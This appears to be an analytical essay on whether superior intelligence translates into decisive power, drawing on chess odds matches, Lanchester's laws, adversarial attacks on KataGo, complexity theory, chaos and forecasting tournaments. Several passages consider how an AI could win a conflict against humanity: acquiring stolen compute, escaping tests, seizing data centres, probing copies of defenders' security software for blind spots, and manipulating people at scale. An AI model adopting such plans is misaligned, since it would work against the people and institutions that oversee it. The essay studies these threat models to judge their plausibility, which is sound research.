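The economist Thomas Schelling had already argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer may gain power by giving up choices. One of his examples is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller will not believe a bare refusal to pay more, because both know that the buyer would still gain at $18,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, promising to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would now lose $3,000 by buying at $18,000, and the seller can see that he will refuse. If the seller would rather accept $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets his price.

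This can work even if the buyer is no cleverer than the seller, provided that he makes a commitment he cannot undo and the seller learns of it in time to respond. In Chicken, a driver who visibly locks his steering wheel leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing. An opponent who fully understands this will swerve, but one who is too slow or stubborn to understand it may not, so the tactic can work better against an intelligent opponent than against a foolish one.

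In a game of chicken, however, a smarter player may commit first. If it foresees that a rival is about to lock his steering wheel, it can lock its own before he does. An AI might also be unusually good at making commitments. It could publish the program that controls its car, let the other driver inspect it, and give up the ability to change it. The human would then have to swerve to avoid a crash. Foresight is therefore a handicap only to a player that cannot commit before its opponent chooses.

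However, intelligence can make a commitment harder to believe. People can see that a driver who has thrown his steering wheel out of the window can no longer steer. They may doubt that a machine known for finding ways out is equally stuck, and publishing its program does little to reassure them if it might have another way to steer.

Committing first is also dangerous if the other side might already have committed. Let c be the chance that the other driver will go straight whatever happens, and suppose he will otherwise swerve. If we treat the ranks in the table as amounts, going straight earns an average of 4 − 3c and swerving earns 3 − c, so going straight is better when c is below one half. But a crash may be much worse than the other results. If it were worth −100 instead of 1, going straight would be better only if c were below about 1%. A player that can judge c accurately has an advantage,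 because it will know when going straight is safe. But the advantage disappears once the opponent has made a commitment that both sides know he cannot undo. The player can then only swerve or crash, however intelligent it is.

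## When a weaker player wins: handicaps, numbers and blind spots

A weaker player with no proven strategy and no way to commit first may still win by starting with more pieces, bringing more soldiers, or finding a mistake that the stronger player reliably makes. Chess enthusiasts and computer scientists have tested whether extra pieces or reliable mistakes are enough to beat programs far stronger than any human. Large differences in numbers are harder to test, so military theorists and economists estimate their effect with simple equations.

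### An amateur against Stockfish

Chess players have long evened up unequal games by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which they call giving odds. In the essay on brains and brawn, titotal used odds to find out how much extra material an amateur needs to beat Stockfish. titotal's online ratings correspond to roughly 1100 on the international scale, and the version of Stockfish in the test had an estimated rating of 3549. Without odds, the Elo formula gives titotal an expected score of about one point in 1.3 million games. titotal removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played it at the website's strongest setting, which gave the program one second per move.

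| Pieces Stockfish played without | Usual value in pawns | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | Lost every game |
| Rook | 5 | One win in about 50 games |
| Two bishops | 6 | Two wins in four games |
| Queen | 9 | Nine wins in ten games |

The winning method was to avoid large mistakes and swap pieces at every chance. At queen odds, titotal began with pieces worth 39 pawns against Stockfish's 30, or 30% more. Once both sides had swapped their knights and bishops, the totals were 27 and 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. Rook odds were much harder than the usual piece values suggest, because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so titotal was in effect playing the opening on equal terms.

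The samples are small, and converting an online rating to the international scale is guesswork. Even so, nine wins in ten against such an opponent show that a vastly better player can lose from some starting positions.

Several readers, including Branwen, objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. Its developers tune it for ordinary chess, where it would never start a queen down. It also chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, so it may reject a trap that an amateur would almost certainly fall into. Strong human players do set such traps. One reader pointed to the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who deliberately gave up his queen in every game of an online series and still climbed to a rating of 2500 on that site. If these readers were right, titotal had measured how well Stockfish handles an unfamiliar problem, and a program designed for that problem would do much better.

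### Programs built to play at a disadvantage

Volunteers have since built such programs from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learned by playing against itself. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes retraining the program's neural network on games at knight odds against another program that imitated strong human players. The retrained version beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds, with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten in matches against grandmasters at the same odds.

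The way the program looks ahead matters as much as its training. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) tested two search methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent. With the ordinary method, the program won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% when it examined 800, but only 25% when it examined 20,000. Its results got worse because the deeper it searched, the more its calculations assumed perfect replies from the opponent. Joshi's method stops refining the opponent's likely replies after a short search but keeps improving the program's own moves, so the calculations still allow for some mistakes by the opponent. With this method, the program won 37%, 58% and 82% of games at the same three settings.

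This is what game theory would predict. A minimax strategy protects a player against a perfect opponent, but at queen odds a perfect opponent would beat the program whatever strategy it used. The program does better by gambling on the mistakes its actual opponent is likely to make.

The resulting programs have played more than a million games online, many against the world's best players. The time limits in the table are minutes for the whole game plus seconds added for each move.

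| Odds Leela gave | Opponent | Human's time limit | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 18 | 83% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Slow (classical) | 8 | 44% |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 16 | 88% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 59 | 75% |
| Rook | 17 club players and masters | 90 min + 30 s | 31 | 71% |
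| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | 34 | 41% |
| Queen | Players with one-minute ratings over 3000 | 1 min | 446 | 81% |

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, reported several of these results on a computer chess forum. Nakamura's score at knight odds was poor, but Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, notes that other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version, with no wins. Nakamura later tried rook odds and lost again, by 9.5 to 4.5. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura was surprised the larger handicap had not helped him more.

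Humans do much better against Leela in odds games when they have time to think. Joel Benjamin won a slow match at knight odds with two wins, five draws and one loss, according to Kaufman's account, quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). In *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025), Kaufman compares fast and slow games at rook odds. Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. He estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400, the level of an International Master, would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds. Leela might have scored better in the slow games with more computing time, because it moved at the same fast pace as in the fast games and one graphics card was running up to twelve slow games at once.

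The Jerusalem games also show how accurately a player with an extra rook had to play to win. Every human winner scored at least 97% for accuracy in Stockfish's analysis, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Leela usually won by keeping the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something, and then gaining from further small errors. The nine men's morris program raised its opponents' error rate in the same way, but it started from a theoretically drawn position, while Leela started from a theoretically lost one.

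The most recent results are from March 2026, when Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive fast games with a queen against a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters and nine International Masters did not come close to an even score at the slower of the permitted time limits. Xiong, one of the world's best fast-chess players, had a losing record on his first day but eventually won by 20 to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move helped the humans greatly.

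### How much material the skill replaced

These results largely confirm the objection to titotal's test. An amateur rated 1100 beat Stockfish at queen odds nine times out of ten. In March 2026, a participant in the forum discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* said that players below FIDE Master, a title that usually requires a rating of 2300, generally could not win a fast match against Leela at the same odds. The time limits differed, so the program's design does not explain the whole change. But Leela could overcome the loss of a queen against all but strong players, while Stockfish usually lost to an amateur.

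A rook's value can also be expressed in rating points. The leading programs are rated above 3500 in ordinary chess, and Leela without a rook is about level in slow games with a human rated 2400. Starting without the rook therefore lowers its playing strength by more than 1,000 points, although ratings for programs and humans are not strictly on the same scale. Against human masters, a skill advantage of that size can make up for the absence of about an eighth of an army's nominal value.

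For decades, nearly everyone thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent in slow chess. That history is a reason to distrust guesses such as Hoel's about a thirty-second head start in StarCraft, especially when nobody has yet built a player that specialises in playing with that handicap.

However, the matches do not suggest that skill can make up for a shortage of any size, because the material gaps were modest. A player receiving queen odds starts with only 1.3 times as much material as Leela. An AI that began a conflict with some stolen computers might face opponents with thousands of times its resources, although, unlike a chess player, it could try to acquire more.

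The humans also played without computers. Kaufman refused to pay anyone suspected of using a chess program, which made sense because a program with an extra rook should win if it just avoids gross mistakes. Leela's method depends on its opponents overlooking things. Defenders with a reliable AI of their own would overlook less, even if that AI were somewhat weaker than the attacker's.

### When one side has ten times as many units

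Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published two simple models during the First World War of how numbers combine with fighting ability. Suppose a small force has x units, each of which destroys enemy units at a rate a, and a large force has y units, each of which destroys them at a rate b. If every unit can aim at any enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dx/dt = −by  and  dy/dt = −ax

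It follows that ax² − by² stays the same throughout the battle. The two sides are evenly matched when

ax² = by²

Under Lanchester's square law, if a small force is outnumbered 10 to 1, each of its units must be 100 times as effective as an enemy unit to match the larger force. Numbers count twice because the larger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

Sometimes extra units cannot all join in, for instance when soldiers meet one at a time on a narrow bridge. The same mathematics covers two sides that fire blindly into an area, where each side's hits depend on how many targets happen to be there:

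dx/dt = −bxy  and  dy/dt = −axy

Now ax − by stays constant, and the sides are evenly matched when ax = by. Under this linear law, a force outnumbered 10 to 1 needs only ten times the effectiveness per unit to match its opponent.

Whether the square law or the linear law applies can decide who wins. Suppose 100 units fight 1,000, and each of the 100 is fifty times as effective as each opponent. Under the square law, the smaller force's strength (ax²) is 500,000 and the larger force's (by²) is 1,000,000, taking b as 1, so the larger force wins with about 707 survivors. Under the linear law, the smaller force wins with 80 survivors.

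A clever commander might not need to be a hundred times as effective, because good planning can change the battle itself. Suppose the commander of the 100 can catch the enemy in ten separate groups of 100 and fight them one after another. Each group has only 100² to contribute, so the condition for a draw becomes

a × 100² = 10 × b × 100²

and a needs to be only ten times b, even though every engagement follows the square law. The larger side has the opposite aim, which is to keep its forces together or at least able to help one another.

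If the enemy stays together, the smaller side has to make each unit more effective, and its equipment may limit how much it can do so. If a type of drone already hits its target a quarter of the time, perfect guidance could at most quadruple its hits. That would offset odds of 2 to 1 under the square law and 4 to 1 under the linear law. A superintelligence might design a much better drone, but would then need to build and test it.

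Both laws treat units as identical and leave out terrain, supplies, retreat and surrender, and they often fit real battles badly. They are more useful for making claims about superior ability specific. Someone who says that a much smarter side would defeat a force ten times its size should be able to explain how the smarter side would become ten or a hundred times as effective, or how it would avoid fighting the whole force at once.

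### Allowing for luck

Lanchester's equations give the same winner every time for the same starting numbers. Economists allow for luck with a contest success function, which turns each side's strength into a chance of winning. A common version, associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, is

p = (ax)^m / ((ax)^m + y^m)

Here p is the first side's chance of winning, and x and y are the resources the two sides put in. The number a is how effective the first side's resources are, unit for unit, compared with the second's. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how closely the result follows the difference in strength. If m is zero, each side has a 50% chance whatever it puts in. If m is very large, the stronger side almost always wins.

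Suppose one side has a tenth of the other's resources but uses them five times as effectively. With x = 1, y = 10, a = 5 and m = 1,

p = 5 / (5 + 10) ≈ 0.33

If m is 2, its chance falls to 20%, and if m is 5, to 3%. Luck helps this side because its skill does not fully make up for its lack of resources. If it were twenty times as effective instead of five, it would be the stronger side overall, and a higher m would raise its chance, from 67% at m = 1 to 97% at m = 5.

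A decisive strategic advantage requires much more than even odds. To have a 99% chance of winning with a tenth of the resources, the first side must be about 25 times as effective as the second if m is 5, but 990 times if m is 1. An aggressor that cannot risk losing would therefore need an enormous advantage in a conflict where luck plays a large part.

Chess appears to be extremely decisive in this sense. titotal broke even when Stockfish had pieces worth 33 pawns against 39, so Stockfish's effectiveness in the formula is only 39/33, or about 1.18. With equal pieces, the ratings make Stockfish a favourite by about 1.3 million to one. For both to be true, 1.18 to the power m must be about 1.3 million, so m is more than 80. This figure is very rough, because it comes from four games and a program unsuited to playing at odds. But it does explain how losing two bishops could bring such an overwhelming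 favourite level. The program got only slightly more out of each piece, and a long game without dice or hidden cards magnified the difference.

Nobody has measured m for a conflict between an AI system and the rest of the world, so a chess rating gap is a poor guide to how such a conflict would go. This holds even if the AI were as far ahead of people in general intelligence as Stockfish is in chess.

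### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

A player can also beat a stronger one without luck or extra material. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than the best humans. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position but had no access to the numbers inside the network.

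The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from making such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the repaired program. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human level. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. Examining more positions per move helped KataGo, but even at ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a very good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

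The attacker was bad at Go in general. Human amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle because they rank all players on a single scale. The attacker's score of 97% would put it about 600 points above KataGo, yet its losses to amateurs would put it far below. KataGo is highly exploitable, although almost nobody can beat it by playing ordinary Go well.

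Humans can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then used its method, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Knowing the blind spot let Pelrine beat this more skilful player even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone.

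### Repairs that did not hold

KataGo's developers responded by having it practise from positions that arise in the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | New attacker's wins | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from known attack positions | 91% | 512 |
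| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 81% | 512 |
| A new program built on a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The attacker that won 91% used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and the rules then forbade it to take one back. In the second defence, the researchers alternately trained an attacker to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the attacker. The hardened program beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one learned another version of the ring attack with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The third defence tested whether the fault lay in KataGo's type of neural network, which might concentrate too much on small areas of the board. The researchers built a player on a different type of network, a vision transformer, but it was also vulnerable to the ring attack.

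The defences had some effect. The attacker that won 81% of its games won only 4% when the hardened program examined 4,096 positions per move, though another attacker still won 42% at 65,536 positions. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. But each repair covered only the attacks KataGo had practised against, not other versions that a human would recognise as the same trick.

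David Wu, who created KataGo, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases" in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* When Tseng and colleagues revised their paper in January 2025, none of the three defences had withstood newly trained attackers. The newest KataGo network they had attacked dated from May 2024, and a ring attack beat it in 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Later networks may be stronger, so the result does not prove that the weakness is permanent. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a much larger variety of attacks might remove it, or that a program could keep learning while its opponents searched for weaknesses.

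### Who could use a blind spot

The attackers that found these tricks were themselves trained AI programs, so their success doesn't show that people will always find a way to defeat a superhuman machine. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they did. Their second attacker needed about 2,200 days of computing on a powerful graphics processor, roughly 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Pelrine's wins show that a person can use such a method after a machine has found it, but not that a person would have found it alone.

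The attackers could also lose thousands of games without penalty, and the copy of KataGo they practised against did not learn from its defeats. The developers of a dangerous AI system would have similar advantages while they could test a copy of it in isolation. If the system escaped and then changed itself, or learned about the tests, a weakness they had found might be gone. People opposing a real system might also get only one attempt, and a trick that works 81% of the time is much less attractive if failure reveals the plan.

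An AI system trying to defeat human defenders could use the same method, practising against copies of their security software or AI advisers until it found a mistake they reliably made. Using advisers from several developers would help less if they shared a blind spot. Wang and colleagues' attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. Those rates are low, but an ordinary player as weak as the attacker would expect to win essentially no games, and human players later beat both programs with the ring attack.

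## Planning that is too hard to compute or too uncertain to predict

An agent planning a coup or a war might have every relevant fact and still lack the time to work out the best plan. Even with unlimited computing power, it might be unable to predict the results of its actions. Critics have used both difficulties to argue that extra intelligence soon stops bringing extra power.

### Problems that outgrow any computer

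Computational complexity theory describes how the work of solving a type of problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Sorting twice as many names takes a computer only slightly more than twice as long, but other problems quickly become unmanageable as they grow. A salesman planning a round trip through 25 cities has about 3 × 10²³ possible routes, and adding one more city multiplies that number by 25.

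Finding the shortest route can be very hard, but checking whether a proposed route is under 5,000 kilometres takes only some addition. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution in this way. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no method can quickly solve every case of an NP-hard problem.

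A wider class, PSPACE, contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest of them are PSPACE-complete. Even writing out the solution to such problems may take too long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving 64 discs takes at least 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, or about 585 billion years at one move per second.

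Some problems are undecidable, which means that no program can answer every case correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that one such problem is telling whether a given program will ever stop running, so a superintelligent program could not solve every case either.

### How hard planning is

Tom Bylander studied a very simple kind of planning in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994). The world consists of facts that are either true or false, the planner knows which are true, and the result of every action is certain. With 100 facts, such a world can be in about 10³⁰ states. Bylander proved that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a given goal is PSPACE-complete, even if each action requires at most two facts to hold and changes at most two.

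Opponents make planning harder still. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board requires time that grows exponentially with n. J. M. Robson proved a similar result for draughts in 1984. Neither result depends on the common belief that NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon considered a planner that cannot see the full state of the world and whose actions have uncertain results. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999), they asked whether any plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability when there is no deadline. They proved that this is undecidable. With a deadline, a computer could in principle check every plan, but the number of plans is enormous. If the planner chooses between two actions at each step and then makes one of two possible observations,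 the number of different plans for T steps is

2^(2^T − 1)

For ten steps, that is about 10³⁰⁸.

All these theorems concern whole families of problems, so they do not show that any particular problem is too hard to solve. Robson proved that draughts is hard on ever larger boards, but Schaeffer's team solved it on the ordinary board.

### From hard problems to weak machines

*Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs an argument that these limits will keep AI weak, drawing mainly on the technologist Ramez Naam. In a shortened form, it runs as follows:

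1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences, so the consequences of AI will be small too.

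Naam's main example is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard.

Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each premise questionable or false. A problem's complexity class usually describes its worst cases, and typical cases can be much easier. Researchers have found the shortest route for a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities. A planning program described in 2012 took 14.5 seconds to find a plan for a problem with 989,250 possible actions and 5,185 variables, once it had translated the problem into logic.

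An agent can also settle for a solution that is nearly as good as the best. By 2007, researchers had found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An army would not lose a war because its supply routes were 0.05% longer than necessary.

Another option is to make the problem easier. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor. An AI that cannot work out how to defeat ten rivals at once might look for a plan that involves only two of them.

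Branwen also points out that complexity classes ignore how fast a particular machine is. Careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude, which Branwen thinks could let an agent handle problems two or ten times as large. The actual gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. If a problem of size n takes n² steps, a million times more computing power lets an agent solve a problem a thousand times larger. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same increase adds only about 20 to n. Extra speed therefore helps little with problems that really are exponential, and agents have to rely on approximations and easier cases instead.

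An opponent can sometimes ensure that a planner faces a hard case of a problem. Quicksort, a common sorting method, is usually fast, but an attacker who chooses its input can make it slow. Cryptography depends on deliberately generating hard cases. Defenders in a wider conflict seldom have this much control over the problem an attacker must solve.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, argues that if NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, that limits human brains as much as computers. To defeat humanity, robots would only need better heuristics, or rules of thumb, than the imperfect ones that people inherited from evolution. Aaronson adds that a fast method for all NP problems might hasten a robot uprising but would not guarantee one.

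Complexity alone does not protect people from being outperformed by machines. Chess and Go on large boards are hard in the formal sense, yet programs play both far better than any human. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold had argued that people who work on computationally hard mathematics need never fear for their jobs. But in August 2026 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that language models could now solve important open problems in mathematics.

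Aaronson's point leaves open how much better a machine's heuristics could be, and how much it would gain from them. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) describes an experiment on this question with the chess program Stockfish. The program analysed 100 positions from the middle of games, and its best three moves after searching 2³⁴ positions (about 17 billion) served as the standard. Stockfish was about as likely to choose one of those moves after searching 2²³ positions as after searching 2³⁰, 128 times as many. Above about 2¹⁹ positions, doubling the search changed its choice only about 5% of the time.

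These diminishing returns may partly be due to chess itself. If perfect play leads to a draw, many positions have several equally good moves, and a longer search cannot improve on them. Even according to the paper, a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. That counts against the argument's last two premises.

### Diminishing returns to self-improvement

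The same argument has a version about machines that improve themselves. Bostrom's simplest model gives exponential growth, but growth would be much slower if designing better machines brought the diminishing returns that Princeton CITP suggested. If I is the machine's intelligence and t is time, one possibility is

dI/dt ∝ log I

Intelligence then grows roughly in proportion to t log t, barely faster than linearly. The post presents diminishing returns as very plausible but not certain.

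Naam went further and suggested that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen replies that such an AI could copy itself and get a successor that is just as intelligent. A more charitable reading of Naam is that each improvement takes more computing power than the last. Growth then levels off if the supply of computing power is fixed, but an AI that earns money or takes over data centres can increase the supply, so how far self-improvement goes would depend partly on who controls the chips.

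### Errors that keep doubling

More computing does not help an agent that lacks the facts it needs to predict the future. In a chaotic system, two starting points that are almost identical soon lead to very different results. An error in measuring the starting point grows, at least at first, roughly exponentially:

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the error at the start, δ(t) is the error after time t, and λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful. The forecast then stays useful until time

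T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

T grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ units of time, so measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds (ln 1000)/λ to T, which is about ten doubling times because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If errors double every day, a thousandfold improvement in the instruments lets the forecaster see about ten days further ahead, and another thousandfold improvement adds about ten more.

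*Limits of the Technological Singularity* illustrates this with an object whose position x, in metres, changes every second according to a simple rule:

x(t) = x(t − 1)² − 1.9

The rule involves no chance, and anyone who knows the starting position exactly can calculate every later one. If the measured starting position is off by a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. With a measurement a million times more precise, it fails after 74 seconds. Even reducing the error to 10⁻³⁵ metres, around the smallest length that has meaning in physics, would make the original forecast last only about three times as long.

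The formula assumes that small errors grow at the same rate as large ones, but in the atmosphere, small errors grow faster. Each halving of the measurement error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If, for illustration, the first halving added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days, however good the instruments became. The weather researchers the paper cites concluded that local forecasts will never reach beyond 15 or 16 days.

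Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that weather simulations did worse than a guess based on the local climate after about ten days. On these figures, a perfect forecaster could extend that limit by only five or six days.

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to reply to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined in 1814 that an intellect with complete knowledge of the present could calculate the whole future. No physical intellect could have that knowledge, because every instrument has limited precision and quantum physics leaves some uncertainty about the position and motion of every atom. In some chaotic systems, this uncertainty takes surprisingly little time to grow large enough to affect visible events.

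A chaotic system can still have predictable patterns. July in London will probably be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson think that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. In some systems, however, the patterns change unpredictably, so finding them offers little help.

Human behaviour may also be chaotic. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can be, but nobody has established how far this affects the brain as a whole. If chaos does affect the whole brain, even a superintelligence could not always predict how a person would respond to what it said, and it would find it harder to control that person precisely over the long term. This gives limited protection against manipulation, because a fraudster who writes to a million people does not need to know which of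 them will reply.

### Skill beyond the horizon

Barak and Edelman apply the same idea to companies and countries. They expect even the best forecasts to become less accurate the further ahead they reach, until a simple rule of thumb does just as well. Beyond that point, more skill, data or computing power brings almost no benefit. They quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies exceptionally good forecasters. He advises them to ignore "clocklike" questions, which simple rules can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer, because effort pays off most on the questions in between.

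Because of this horizon, Barak and Edelman expect more from an AI engineer than from an AI chief executive. They admit that they use the word "chaotic" loosely. Scientists can estimate how quickly errors grow in a weather forecast, but nobody has a comparable figure for a war or a change of government, so the horizon in politics could be weeks for some questions and decades for others.

They also think long-term planning is hard to train. Suppose an AI receives feedback only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. Over 1,000 steps, it would receive useful feedback in only about one attempt in 23,000. Developers can reduce this difficulty by rewarding progress along the way, but only if they can recognise it.

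One reader objected that an AI would need only one long-term plan that people could not match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. That asks too much, since nobody can prove this for the real world. Another reader's example of a long-term plan that worked was Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. It was far from obvious that the outline would succeed until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. But mathematical facts do not change while someone is working on them, and Hamilton's plan had no opponent trying to stop it.

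*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) argues that AI's advantage matters most in strategy. Foresight in business depends on combining many weak signals, and people do this badly because they ignore how often similar ventures have failed and trust a few striking cases. But an AI could be much better at weighing today's signals and still be unable to predict events beyond some horizon, because no signal of them exists yet.

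### Acting without a long forecast

An agent can sometimes steer a system without predicting its behaviour far in advance. Suppose errors in controlling an unstable machine double every second, starting from one millimetre. An operator who plans twenty seconds of movements and takes no further measurements will be off by about a kilometre at the end. If the operator instead measures the position to within a millimetre and corrects it four times a second, the error grows to only about 1.2 millimetres between corrections.

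Branwen quotes a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and "all processes that are unstable we shall control". Instability can make control easier, because a small push in the right place soon has a large effect. But von Neumann was lecturing about the weather, and people still cannot steer a hurricane. Control requires quick reactions and a means of pushing the system, and an agent without resources may lack the means.

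Keeping options open is another substitute for prediction. A general may not know which of two roads the enemy will use, and will lose if that road is undefended. Putting the whole army on one road gives a 50% chance of success. Keeping it between the two roads raises the chance to 90% if it can reach the right one in time in nine cases out of ten. This requires a mobile army, but not better forecasting.

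Agents can also replan whenever they learn something new. Chess programs choose a move, wait for the reply and then search from the new position, without committing to a plan for the whole game. An AI chief executive could do the same, so its advantage need not come from the sort of elaborate, inflexible strategy that Barak and Edelman find implausible.

This reply to the claim that unpredictability makes intelligence useless in the long run is strong, but it is weaker when an agent cannot undo its actions. An AI that openly attacks a government cannot go back to being a trusted assistant if the attack starts badly. Its opponents can also respond to events as they unfold, keep reserves and revise their plans, and they may have more resources for doing so.

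### AI systems against expert forecasters

Forecasting tournaments directly test whether AI can predict events better than people can. The platform Metaculus regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, which it calls bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results for the latest season. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

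| Season | AI team's score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The AI team almost closed the gap within about a year. Its deficit in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck, as was its spring deficit, for which Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The best people still did slightly better than the best individual bots. Four of the ten professionals finished the summer above every bot, but people took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

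AI systems have done at least as well elsewhere. According to de Neufville, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, in August 2026. He works with a company that makes such agents, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions the institute generates from economic, financial and other data, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. On questions from prediction markets and similar platforms,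 which more often concern unusual events, one system from Cassi AI also ranked above them.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares machines that keep improving with people who stopped forecasting two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself says that its estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

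The result on market questions has another weakness. Forecasters receive the current market price along with the question, so they can do well by staying close to it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the records of 527 forecasters, human and artificial. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

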